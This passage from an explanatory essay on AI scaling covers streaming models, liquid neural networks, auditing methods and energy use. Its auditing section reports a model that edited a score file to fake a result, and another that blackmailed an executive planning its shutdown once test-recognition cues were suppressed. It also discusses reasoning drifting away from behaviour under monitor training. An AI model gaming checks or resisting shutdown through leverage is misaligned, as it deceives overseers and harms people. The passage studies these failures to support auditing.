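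A developer could settle the matter by updating one copy of a model's weights as it did six months of real work at a firm, while giving a second copy only the notes. If the first copy then did better than the second on the firm's tasks and no worse on old ones, Douglas would be right in the stronger sense. A six-month trial that began now would end in April 2027.

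## Perceiving a continuous stream, and the liquid network experiments

Most language models process the complete input, then write the answer one token at a time, and take in nothing new until they have finished. This suits an expenses assistant, which can read a whole claim before it answers. But a simultaneous interpreter has to start before the speech ends, and a driver has to act on a view that keeps changing.

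Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction*, a survey of streaming language models, express the difference with a function φ(t), the amount of input that the model has processed when it writes its t-th token. If the input has M tokens, an ordinary model has φ(t) = M from its first word to its last. For an interpreter, the amount grows as she speaks:

φ(1) ≤ φ(2) ≤ … ≤ M

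Engineers call a system that can listen and speak at the same time full-duplex.

### Why taking turns suits a stream badly

A model samples video at fixed intervals. Epoch AI's estimate for screen recordings uses two frames a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves 14 metres between frames, and the model misses whatever happens in that time. If the model then writes a 40-token reply at 50 tokens a second, the car moves another 22 metres before the reply is complete. Sampling more often shortens the gap between frames but gives the model more to process, which may slow its reply.

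Video also fills the context window. At Epoch AI's figure of 500 tokens a second, a window of a million tokens lasts 33 minutes.

The model has no clock either. It receives tokens in order, so unless the software adds timestamps, two heart readings a second apart look the same as two readings an hour apart.

### Listening while speaking

Engineers have familiar ways to handle the memory problem. A model can encode each frame once, as it arrives, and cache the result. To stop the cache growing, the software can drop tokens that seem unimportant, merge similar ones, or keep only a recent stretch plus a few early tokens that keep attention stable. These three methods all lose information, as any fixed-size memory does.

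Listening and speaking at once is harder, because a transformer takes a single sequence as input. If the user's next word arrives just after the model has written the 100th token of a conversation, that word and the model's next word both belong at position 101, and it is unclear which should be able to use information from the other.

Tong and colleagues describe four ways around this. The simplest is to reprocess everything whenever new input arrives, which keeps the order used in training but repeats a lot of computation. If 10,000 tokens arrive in batches of 100, the model processes 505,000 tokens in total. A second way is to merge each new piece of input with the latest piece of output into one combined token, which requires changing the architecture and retraining. Interleaving puts input and output into one sequence in chronological order. Grouping keeps them in two sequences, each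 numbered separately.

The system also needs a rule for when to speak. A fixed rule might keep the output three words behind the input, but an interpreter working from German would often have to begin an English sentence before hearing the verb. Some systems pause when the model's confidence drops, and others learn from examples to output a token that means "wait". Systems can also learn timing through reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines output quality and delay, as the speech interpreter Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 did.

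Interleaving and grouping keep the transformer, so full-duplex conversation doesn't seem to need a new architecture. Most of this work counts as scaling on the middle reading of "scaling alone", which allows reinforcement learning and better data. The weak point is the data. Tong and colleagues say that little large-scale training material supports real-time interaction. Collecting more web pages won't help much, because they contain what somebody wrote but not when a listener would have interrupted. The survey also doesn't rank the systems on a common test, so it's unclear how much accuracy they give up for speed.

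Delay remains a problem even for a model that can listen and speak at once, because larger models are slower on the same chip and a car has to carry its chip. This is one reason some researchers have tried to build very small networks that keep track of time.

### A neuron with a variable speed

The best-known result of that effort is the liquid neural network. Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner began work on it in Vienna in 2015 and continued at MIT with Daniela Rus, who directs its computer science laboratory, CSAIL. They modeled it on the worm *C. elegans*, which moves with great dexterity using about 300 neurons. The worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so the researchers could describe them with smooth equations and train the resulting network by backpropagation.

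The idea first appeared in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018). Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, gave it the form that became standard. Each neuron has a state x, which changes at this rate:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] × x + f(x, I) × A

I is the input, τ is the neuron's basic time constant, A is a number that the network learns, and f is a small neural network that reads the input and the current states. A time constant measures how slowly a state changes. After one time constant, the state has moved about 63% of the way to where it is heading. In an ordinary continuous-time network the time constant never changes, but here it depends on f:

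τ_sys = τ / (1 + τ × f)

Suppose τ is one second and A is 1. When f is 0, the time constant is one second and the state drifts towards zero. When the input raises f to 9, the time constant falls to a tenth of a second and the state moves towards 0.9. A slow neuron averages out flicker over many frames, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres during a one-second time constant. The car travels under 3 metres during the shorter one, but the faster neuron passes on more of the flicker. A liquid network can learn to respond slowly on a straight road and quickly when a bend appears.

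The network learns τ, A and the weights inside f during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Only the states and their time constants change in use. Hasani and colleagues proved that a time constant can't exceed τ or fall below a minimum that the weights determine, and that a state can't move outside the range set by zero and A. So a burst of glare, however bright, can't send the network's output to infinity.

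In the researchers' tests on seven sets of time-series data, the liquid network had the best score on four. Its squared error in predicting traffic was 41% lower than the next best network's, but its lead in detecting whether a room was occupied was less than a tenth of a percentage point. On one test of recognising people's activities, it came last of five. The researchers also warned that it would not be the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies, so its variable speed does little to help it keep track of a year of correspondence.

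### The closed-form solution

Because f depends on the state we are solving for, a computer has to solve the equation in small steps. Suppose a neuron starts at zero with f held at 9, and we want its state a tenth of a second later. The true answer is 0.569. The solver that Hasani and colleagues designed gives 0.45 in one step and 0.553 in ten, so greater accuracy requires more computation for every neuron at every moment.

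In 2022 Hasani and his colleagues published a formula that goes straight to the answer:

x(t) = σ(−f × t) × g + [1 − σ(−f × t)] × h

Here f, g and h are small networks that read the input and the state, t is the time since the last observation, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula blends the outputs of g and h, shifting towards h as time passes. If f is 2 per second, the state is 45% g and 55% h after a tenth of a second, and 12% g and 88% h after a full second. Changing the input changes f, and therefore how fast the blend shifts.

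Because the time t is an ordinary input, a network of this kind can handle video with dropped frames or patient readings taken at odd hours. *MTLiquid* (2026), which applies the formula to health monitoring, describes this as the formula's main advantage for irregular data.

Hasani has described the result as the first closed-form solution to a type of equation that had lacked one since 1907. This slightly overstates the result, because the formula is an approximation that assumes the input stays constant between observations. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, credits later work with an exact version. The survey also reports that the approximation matched the original network's accuracy with much less computation. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that it needs about as much computation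 as an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

### Nineteen neurons in a lane

Liquid networks became famous through an experiment in keeping a car in its lane. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) built a controller of 19 liquid neurons and 253 synapses that turned 32 numbers summarising the camera image into a steering command.

A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to find edges and shapes, produced the 32 numbers. The team trained the two networks together on many hours of human driving around Boston, using the driver's steering as the correct output. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the system had 75,000 trainable parameters. Even if each synapse accounted for ten of them, the controller would have only about 2,500, or 3% of the total. Nearly all the trainable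 parameters were therefore in the convolutional network.

People often repeat the claim without mentioning the convolutional network. Hasani mentioned it in Digital Disruption's *Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future of AI*, where he said that 19 neurons "with a convolutional neural network on top" could drive a car. In July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, he gave only the number of neurons. Even so, 75,000 parameters is about a hundredth of what such systems usually had at the time.

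The team compared the liquid controller with a convolutional network, an LSTM and a continuous-time recurrent network with fixed time constants. In the passive test, the LSTM was best at predicting the human driver's actions from recorded drives. In the active test, the networks steered a real car while the team added random noise to the camera images at three strengths, and the LSTM could no longer drive properly. Lechner told MIT CSAIL that noise became "an insurmountable problem" for the other networks, while the liquid controller resisted it well.

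This is some of the better evidence for scaling's critics, because the network with the lowest error on recorded data, the kind of error that a scaling law predicts, was not the best driver. On the road, a slightly wrong answer moves the car and changes the next image, so small errors can build up in a way they can't on a recording.

The noise test covers only one kind of disturbance, though. Random noise differs from one frame to the next, so any network that averages over time will remove much of it. Averaging nine frames cuts it to a third. Averaging does not remove something that stays in view from frame to frame, such as a mattress on the road. The team also chose the training settings of all the networks by trial, without an exhaustive search, so the rival networks may not have performed as well as they could. A defender of scaling would want to know how the LSTM drove after training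 on noisy images, which would have taken little extra work to test.

Lechner and colleagues claimed only that such controllers suit particular parts of a driving system. They also argued that a network this small is easier to inspect, which is separate from how well it drives.

### Rain on the windscreen

Liquid networks do not keep learning after training, although the word "liquid" suggests that they do. The name of Liquid AI, the company that Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini founded in 2023, encourages the same idea. In the July interview, Hasani told Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, that the networks "are not continual learning systems". Asked for his definition, Hasani said that a continual learner changes its parameters as new data arrive, whereas a liquid network's parameters are fixed after training, as in any other network. The network's dynamics, meaning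 how fast and in which direction its states move, respond to the input.

He gave the example of a self-driving car when rain starts. A conventional network that has never seen rain may treat the drops on the camera as a change in the scene. A liquid network filters out much of the disturbance, because the road underneath hasn't changed.

If adaptation means a lasting change in behaviour, a liquid network doesn't adapt. After a year of driving in the rain every day, it would handle rain exactly as it did on the first day. Its behaviour is closer to in-context learning, except that it retains a handful of states instead of a long text. Critics who want a machine that learns on the job can cite liquid networks as evidence that the right built-in structure helps a fixed model cope better with conditions it has not seen, but not as an example of such a machine.

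### What the search kept

Liquid AI initially hoped that billions of liquid neurons would do for language what 19 had done for steering. But liquid networks are hard to scale because each state depends on the previous one in a complicated, nonlinear way, so a computer has to calculate the states one after another. A transformer can process all the positions in a training passage at once. State-space models such as Mamba can too, because the step from one state to the next is linear. In the July interview, Hasani first said that the closed-form solution allowed billions of neurons, but later put the practical limit at perhaps one to ten million.

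Liquid AI then stopped choosing its architectures by hand. Hasani complains that in every leading laboratory a few senior people decide the design from personal experience. Liquid AI's search program starts with 50 to 100 building blocks, including several kinds of attention, convolution and recurrence. It combines them into candidate networks, runs these on the processor the customer will use, and keeps the ones that do best on speed, memory use and delay without losing quality. It judges quality on about 100 practical tasks because the company found that text-prediction error was a poor guide. The company has studied how such mixtures scale from 10 million to 72 billion parameters.

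On ordinary processors, the search arrived at a very simple design. In LFM2, the company's main family of language models, 70 to 80% of the layers use short convolutions, which make each token's output a weighted mix of the last few tokens. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers that depend on the input, so the layer can pass a telephone number through and weaken a filler word. The remaining layers use attention.

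These models no longer use the differential equation. They keep only the gate from the worm-inspired design, in which f in the original equation also let the input control how strongly a neuron responded. Hasani regards this input dependence as the group's real discovery, and says the group put it into a state-space model about a year and a half before Mamba made the idea popular. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) has since built a liquid gate into attention. The idea seems to be spreading as an addition to the transformer rather than a replacement for it.

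### Hasani on structure and scale

Hasani concludes from the search that "scaling laws define architecture". A small network for a narrow job benefits from built-in structure, such as gates and recurrence, that matches its data. He thinks engineers should remove that structure as a network grows, until little remains except matrix multiplication, as in a transformer. He estimates that alternative designs can do better at sizes up to 100 billion parameters, or perhaps a trillion.

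This is a large concession to scaling from someone whose company sells the alternatives. Labenz goes slightly further in his introduction to the Cognitive Revolution episode, saying that attention-based models still generalise better than any known rival and that the tiny liquid systems haven't scaled to the frontier. But Hasani's evidence for the largest sizes is second-hand, because his company has about 1,000 GPUs and its own scaling studies stopped well short of a trillion parameters. He calls it "a big question mark" whether a network of 100 trillion parameters would still need a gate.

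Hasani's claim is about how much structure engineers should build in by hand. It could easily be mistaken for the stronger view that a model which has learned enough structure from enough data will cover most of the conditions it meets. Neither he nor Labenz says this in the interview, and Hasani says that a robot in the open world very quickly leaves the conditions of its training. Among the people in this debate, Amodei comes closest to the stronger view, though he was not sure of it. Kriuk states it more firmly, but attributes it to opponents.

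Hasani sides with the critics on learning methods. He thinks in-context learning gave language models a rough version of a single algorithm, least squares, which fits a rule to examples by minimizing the squared errors. People also learn by trial and error, by running simulations in their heads and by weighing probabilities. He doubts that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, will produce this range of methods. He would rather find new objectives to set at the start of training, from which several ways of learning might emerge, as in-context learning did. He also expects current algorithms to fall short of what a brain does on 20 watts.

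In 2020, Rus told MIT CSAIL that nature's example shows there is "still a lot of room for improvement" in AI, and that the group had therefore aimed to reduce complexity massively. The group did so for steering. For language, the company she co-founded now releases models with between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, according to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, and The Cognitive Revolution mentions one with 24 billion. These models are small for the field, but the largest are roughly 100,000 times the size of the lane-keeping system or more.

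### Two ways to build a driver

The driverless cars that carry passengers today rely on far more data than the liquid controller. Waymo's model draws on 200 million miles of driving, while the liquid controller learned lane-keeping from 193 gigabytes of Boston driving data. A critic could point out that the controller learned to steer robustly from a tiny fraction of the experience, though steering was all it did. Waymo's model also has to decide when to brake, who goes first at a junction, and what to do about an ambulance coming the wrong way.

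Those decisions depend mostly on recognising things, which a better controller can't help with. In the 2020 system, the 19 neurons received all their information about the road as 32 numbers from the convolutional network. If that network had never learned to tell an ambulance from a van, changing the neurons' time constants could not have supplied that distinction. Built-in structure helps when familiar things look different, as they do in rain, but a fixed model's ability to handle new things depends on what its training covered, which is why the defenders argue for more data.

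The two approaches can also work together. A large model could identify the ambulance a few times a second while a small, fast controller keeps the car steady between the model's outputs. Because the car would depend on the controller's design as well as on the large model's scale, it would support the critics' view if "scaling alone" is read strictly.

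## Auditing what a system did and why

Suppose a car that pairs a large recognition model with a small steering network swerves into a bollard. An investigator could trace which signals inside the two networks turned the wheel. If the large model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the investigator could read that instead. Or the investigator could compare the recorded speed, steering and camera footage with the rules of the road, without examining either network.

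Audits of the mechanism, the written reasoning and the output can give different answers. A recording may prove that a car was in the wrong without explaining why it swerved, and the system's written reasoning may give a false explanation. Scaling helps some of these audits and hurts others.

### From 253 connections to trillions

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* describes a lane-keeping controller with 19 neurons and 253 synapses. At one per second, a person could look at every synapse in about four minutes, while looking at every weight in a model with 5 trillion would take about 158,000 years. An engineer can also plot the activity of all 19 neurons over a drive and check whether any neuron's activity rises on left-hand bends.

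Even in the small system, the inspection leaves out the convolutional network that feeds the controller. If that network mistook a shadow for a kerb, the controller's neurons would show a sensible reaction to a kerb.

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study large models by looking for units bigger than single weights. One such unit is a feature, a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a concept. Another is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one recognisable step, such as copying a name. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable it and see whether the behaviour disappears.

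*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives several reasons why explaining a model's behavior from its internal parts gets harder above about 70 billion weights. Layers can combine in more ways, and each output depends on more parts of the network. Larger networks probably also pack more concepts into the same directions, which is known as superposition. Disabling a part to see what it does can mislead, because other parts sometimes make up for the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists this problem, known as the hydra effect. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent that browses websites for an hour has a broader task, and its inputs keep changing.

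### Whether size or design makes inspection hard

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a small study of two families of open models with between 160 million and 7 billion weights, suggests that size is not the main obstacle to auditing. Venkatesh disabled attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many had to be disabled before a model lost 80% of an ability. For the ability to continue a repeated pattern, the counts were 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. They were between two and six in the Qwen2.5 models, even though the largest of these had five times as many weights as the Pythia model with a count of 22.

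In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share their keys and values, which also shrinks the key-value cache. Most leading models do this too, so they may be easier to inspect than researchers feared. But the two families also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, disabling one head in the first layer wrecked both factual recall and the tracking of names. This shows that both abilities depend on that head, but it doesn't explain how the models perform either task.

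Developers can also train a model to be easy to inspect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights held at zero. On simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights, unlike the weights of ordinary dense models, could be explained one by one, which brings back something like the inspection of single cells.

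The best evidence that scale can help comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026). They put a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, between a transformer and its output. The model's score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. As they increased training computation a thousandfold, the penalty for this constraint stayed small and fixed, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. Their model with 8 billion weights came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

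That result undermines the idea that bigger models must be more opaque. But the developer devised the measures, and the exact sum covers only the last step. It can show that the concept "late payment" raised the probability of the word "refuse", though nobody can directly read how the transformer underneath arrived at "late payment".

### Words that a model does not write

The most ambitious recent attempt to read a large model's internal state is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the words the model produces, now or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand passages, so that it reflects a general tendency and not one sentence. The lens then turns the activity at any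 point into a ranked list of words:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activity at one layer, and J is the average effect that changing h has on the final layer. Norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for every word.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. The model's answer therefore depended on the pattern, which is a much stronger finding than the pattern being present.

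At any one point the lens finds about 25 active patterns, which together never explain more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. How much of the model's behaviour they account for depends on the task. With the strongest patterns removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The lens therefore seems to capture much of the model's silent step-by-step reasoning but little of what it does routinely.

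In a test with a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had made routine, and the researchers do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be sufficient.

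The lens can still reveal things that the output hides. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising a test, which an auditor could not have known from the answers alone.

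We don't know whether the lens works better or worse on larger models. It also needs access to the network's internal activity. Anyone can apply the published code to open models, but only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can use it to audit a closed one. An audit by the developer falls short of the auditability an outsider would want.

### Written reasoning as evidence

If the developer shows a model's written reasoning, an auditor can read it far more easily than the model's internal activity. The reasoning is evidence of why the model acted only if it is connected to what the model does. A refund assistant might write that it refused a claim because the receipt was missing, when it would have refused anyway. An auditor can test this by adding the receipt and running the claim again.

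Training can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) lists several ways this can happen, including training a model to reason more briefly and training it against a monitor. Suppose a monitor penalises the refund assistant whenever its reasoning mentions that a customer seems unaware of her rights. Training may remove the remark without changing the refusals, and the monitor would then report an improvement.

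Anwar and colleagues also propose a repair, an extra stage of training that raises the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer. Mutual information measures how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the assistant would write the same reasoning whether it approved or refused, that reasoning carries no information about the decision. In three models with deliberately damaged reasoning, the extra training restored most or all of what a monitor had lost. Developers can therefore aim for legible reasoning, though models damaged on purpose may be easier to repair than a leading model whose reasoning has drifted for unknown reasons.

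Scaling probably makes systems harder to audit. In Anthropic's experiments, removing the silent patterns hurt performance much less on maths problems solved with written steps than on the same problems answered directly, presumably because the intermediate results were already written down. A more capable model can hold more of these results internally, so it needs to write less to solve the same problem and leaves less for an auditor to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading its reasoning.

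Architecture also affects how easily a system can be audited. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which run their activity through the same layers several times before producing a token and so do more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own legibility than about the precedent, since rivals might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for legible reasoning. If such designs spread, the loss of this kind of audit will be partly the result of a new architecture, not of scale alone.

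### Proofs that anyone can check

A mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates the check. Someone writes the claim and the proof in Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess.

Proof checking is the one kind of audit that scale clearly helps. Larger models find more proofs, and a given proof takes the same effort to check whatever the size of the model that wrote it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès et al., 2026) cites AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as an example of combining a neural network with a checker.

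The proof establishes only the formal statement, however. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 comes out as 0. Someone who used them to prove that an account never goes below zero would have a valid proof, but the customer could still overdraw the account. As Marra and colleagues point out, a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it. "The refund is never more than the price paid" is easy to formalise, but nobody has a formal version of "the assistant treated the customer fairly".

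For most office work, auditing the output therefore means comparing what the model reports with a record of what it did. If an assistant reports a refund of $40, the bank statement can show whether it sent $400. The model must not be able to change the record, as the edited score file shows.

A program can also check an action before it happens, which Marra and colleagues call shielding. A separate layer compares each proposed action with formal rules and blocks or repairs any that break the rules. A shield enforces the rules, whereas penalties during training only make violations less likely. However, the shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about what the system perceives. For example, a rule that a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians has no effect if the recognition model misses the pedestrian.

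### A refund with readable steps

Neurosymbolic systems try to make some of the steps before the output checkable too, by combining learned components with explicit rules. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that explaining a decision afterwards is too late for an agent that spends money. In Yang's view, the system should instead produce readable checkpoints as it runs, and changing a checkpoint should change everything that depends on it.

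Yang uses a refund request as the example, with the check placed at the refund amount. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle, bought 24 days ago, has stopped working. The system might handle the request like this:

1. A neural network reads the email and fills in a form: price $60, age 24 days, probability that the kettle is faulty 93%.
2. Explicit rules take over. A faulty item less than 30 days old gets a full refund, so the amount is $60.
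3. Before any money moves, the system compares the amount with a limit. Anything above $200 goes to a person.

If the network had misread the price as $600, the limit would have blocked the payment, and the reviewer would see which entry was wrong. When an auditor changes the age from 24 days to 40, the system no longer grants the refund, because the rule depends on that entry. With a model that writes out its reasoning, changing the age in that text might not change the decision.

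Yang wants only a few checkpoints in the network to be readable, so that the rest can represent more concepts by letting them overlap. A network with d dimensions can represent only about d concepts if their directions can't overlap, but a number that grows exponentially with d if they can overlap slightly.

The main difficulty is making the network's symbols mean what the rules assume. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Trained only on when to stop, it may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because both labels lead to the right decision. The error shows up when somebody reuses the system in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but still has to stop for people. The refund network could likewise learn to label a kettle "faulty" because the customer's email is angry, if angry customers usually had broken kettles. The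 decision could then be traced through the rules, but the trace would cite a fault when the network had only detected anger.

More data from the same kettles would not necessarily fix this, because the shortcut also fits the new examples. It helps to supervise the symbols directly, for example by having people label which kettles were actually faulty, or to train on cases where the two meanings lead to different decisions. Even with correct symbols, the rules explain only their own part of the decision. They do not explain why the network put the probability at 93%, which is again a question about mechanism.

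The other difficulty is the amount of computation. When the network is uncertain about many facts, an exact answer may require adding up every combination of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Some methods avoid the full calculation by narrowing a lower and an upper bound on the answer and stopping early. If the firm pays whenever the probability of a valid claim is above 80%, bounds of 86% and 93% are enough to decide. Marra and colleagues caution that such methods still struggle when the underlying problem is hard.

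A firm can write its refund policy in an afternoon, but Yang concedes that hand-writing rules for everything a language model covers is intractable, as the decades-long Cyc project to encode general knowledge showed. Yang hopes to merge existing rule systems automatically but has not yet demonstrated a system of that breadth. For now the proposal suits narrow decisions with written policies. Whether it counts against scaling depends on what "alone" means, since under a loose reading a large model may call a rule checker as a tool.

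### Auditing a system that changes every day

Auditors want the system that made a decision to be the same one that passed earlier tests, but users may want it to learn from its mistakes, which would change it. This conflict lies behind Amodei's suggestion that keeping every copy's weights fixed might be a safety measure. He doubted that countries would agree to rule out a line of research, but thought a ban on one specific path was at least not hopeless.

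Chan has made the same point about methods, noting that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that does not change. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes two weeks and a company updates its model's weights every night. The finished report will describe a model that is 14 updates old. If 500 customers each have a version that learns from their own work, there are 500 models to test, and each may behave differently.

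Daily updates affect some kinds of audit more than others. Researchers could recompute the Jacobian lens for each version with fairly little compute, but features and circuits that took them months to identify may no longer mean the same thing. Because the updates would reward whatever users liked, the link between written reasoning and action could weaken without anyone noticing. A proof checker would not be affected. The refund limit would still hold, but what the network classifies as "faulty" might change even if the wording of the rule that uses the term stayed the same.

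Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. An assistant that keeps notes for a year will treat customers differently in December from how it did in January, and no test in January could have covered those notes. Amodei's argument is therefore weaker for a system with memory than for a bare model. But an auditor can read the notes, see which line changed on 3 March, delete it and rerun the claim. A weight update may change billions of numbers, and an auditor cannot read the reason for the update from any of them. Emulated adaptation is therefore easier to audit than native adaptation because it leaves the model itself unchanged, which is also why critics think less of it.

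A company that updates a model's weights can choose how often. Monthly updates, each tested before release, would need 12 audits a year instead of the 365 for nightly updates, but the model would be up to a month out of date. The company can also keep every version, so that an investigator can rerun a disputed decision on the weights that produced it. Saving a one-terabyte model every night takes 365 terabytes a year. If only an adapter a thousandth of that size is updated, its nightly copies take about a third of a terabyte a year.

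How much a model should be allowed to keep learning depends on what checks exist. A model that writes code against a reliable set of tests can be updated every night with little risk to the audit, because the tests work the same way whichever version wrote the program. A model that advises patients has no such tests, so its auditors have to rely on its internal workings and its written reasoning, the kinds of evidence that nightly updates are most likely to undermine.

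## Energy use

A larger model of the same design uses more energy per token, as critics point out. But "AI's energy use" can mean the electricity used by one training run, one answer, or all the world's data centres, and these three amounts have moved in different directions.

### A run, an answer and the total

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. It multiplied 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip use by each chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, then by 2.03 to include other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about 0.75 because chips in training rarely draw their maximum. The chip-hour figure is based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the total could be well off.

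An energy estimate for the final training run leaves out experiments and abandoned models. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), the final run accounted for less than a quarter of research spending on computation at three developers, including OpenAI.

The largest sites could now repeat the Grok 4 run quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946. These figures are capacities, and actual use may be lower. At full load, New Carlisle's machines would use as much electricity in about ten days as xAI's machines used for the whole run, excluding cooling in both cases.

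A single answer uses very little energy. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered Google's machines and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overhead used about 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

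Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is probably the best public figure for a commercial service, but a median doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest prompts use. If 90 prompts take 0.24 Wh each and ten take 10 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh and the average is 1.2 Wh. Google's figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues credit most of the fall to better models, including small ones that learned from larger ones. Some of the fall may therefore come from a smaller model answering the typical prompt, and the 33-fold figure does not control for answer quality.

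Harder tasks use much more energy than typical chatbot queries. IntuitionLabs reports that Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and 3.91 watt-hours for a long answer with reasoning. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that tasks involving agents or reasoning use several to tens of watt-hours.

All data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The totals include non-AI uses such as storing email and streaming films. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%.

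The IEA also says that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If so, the AI-focused centres did roughly 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty. The figure is rough because those centres also train models. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the data-centre total, so chat can't use much of the electricity. Agents, video and training must use far more.

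The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. Its *Energy demand from AI* projected almost the same figure, 945 TWh, a year earlier. Use has grown very quickly since then, but shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build data centres.

### Spreading a run over its answers

In Patel's example, a $500 million training run adds only ten cents to the cost of each of five billion sessions, but training energy is still large when spread over as many prompts. Grok 4's 310 GWh comes to 62 Wh per prompt, about 260 times the energy Google used to answer one.

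| Prompts answered before the model retires | Training energy per prompt | Running energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 62 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| 100 billion | 3.1 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| 1 trillion | 0.31 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The two are equal at about 1.3 trillion prompts. Ostrovsky says ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent 20 prompts a week, it would take about 15 months to reach that number, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. A service with a tenth of the users would take about 12 years at the same rate.

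The table combines one company's energy use for training with another's for running models, so it is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. Including experiments would raise the training figures at least fourfold. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development.

Agents shift the balance of energy use from training towards running the model. After about ten billion tasks at 30 Wh each, running Grok 4 would have used more energy than training it. A company that sells agents therefore has more reason to care about the size of the model it runs, whereas for a chatbot with few users, training uses most of the energy.

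### A person and a model on the same task

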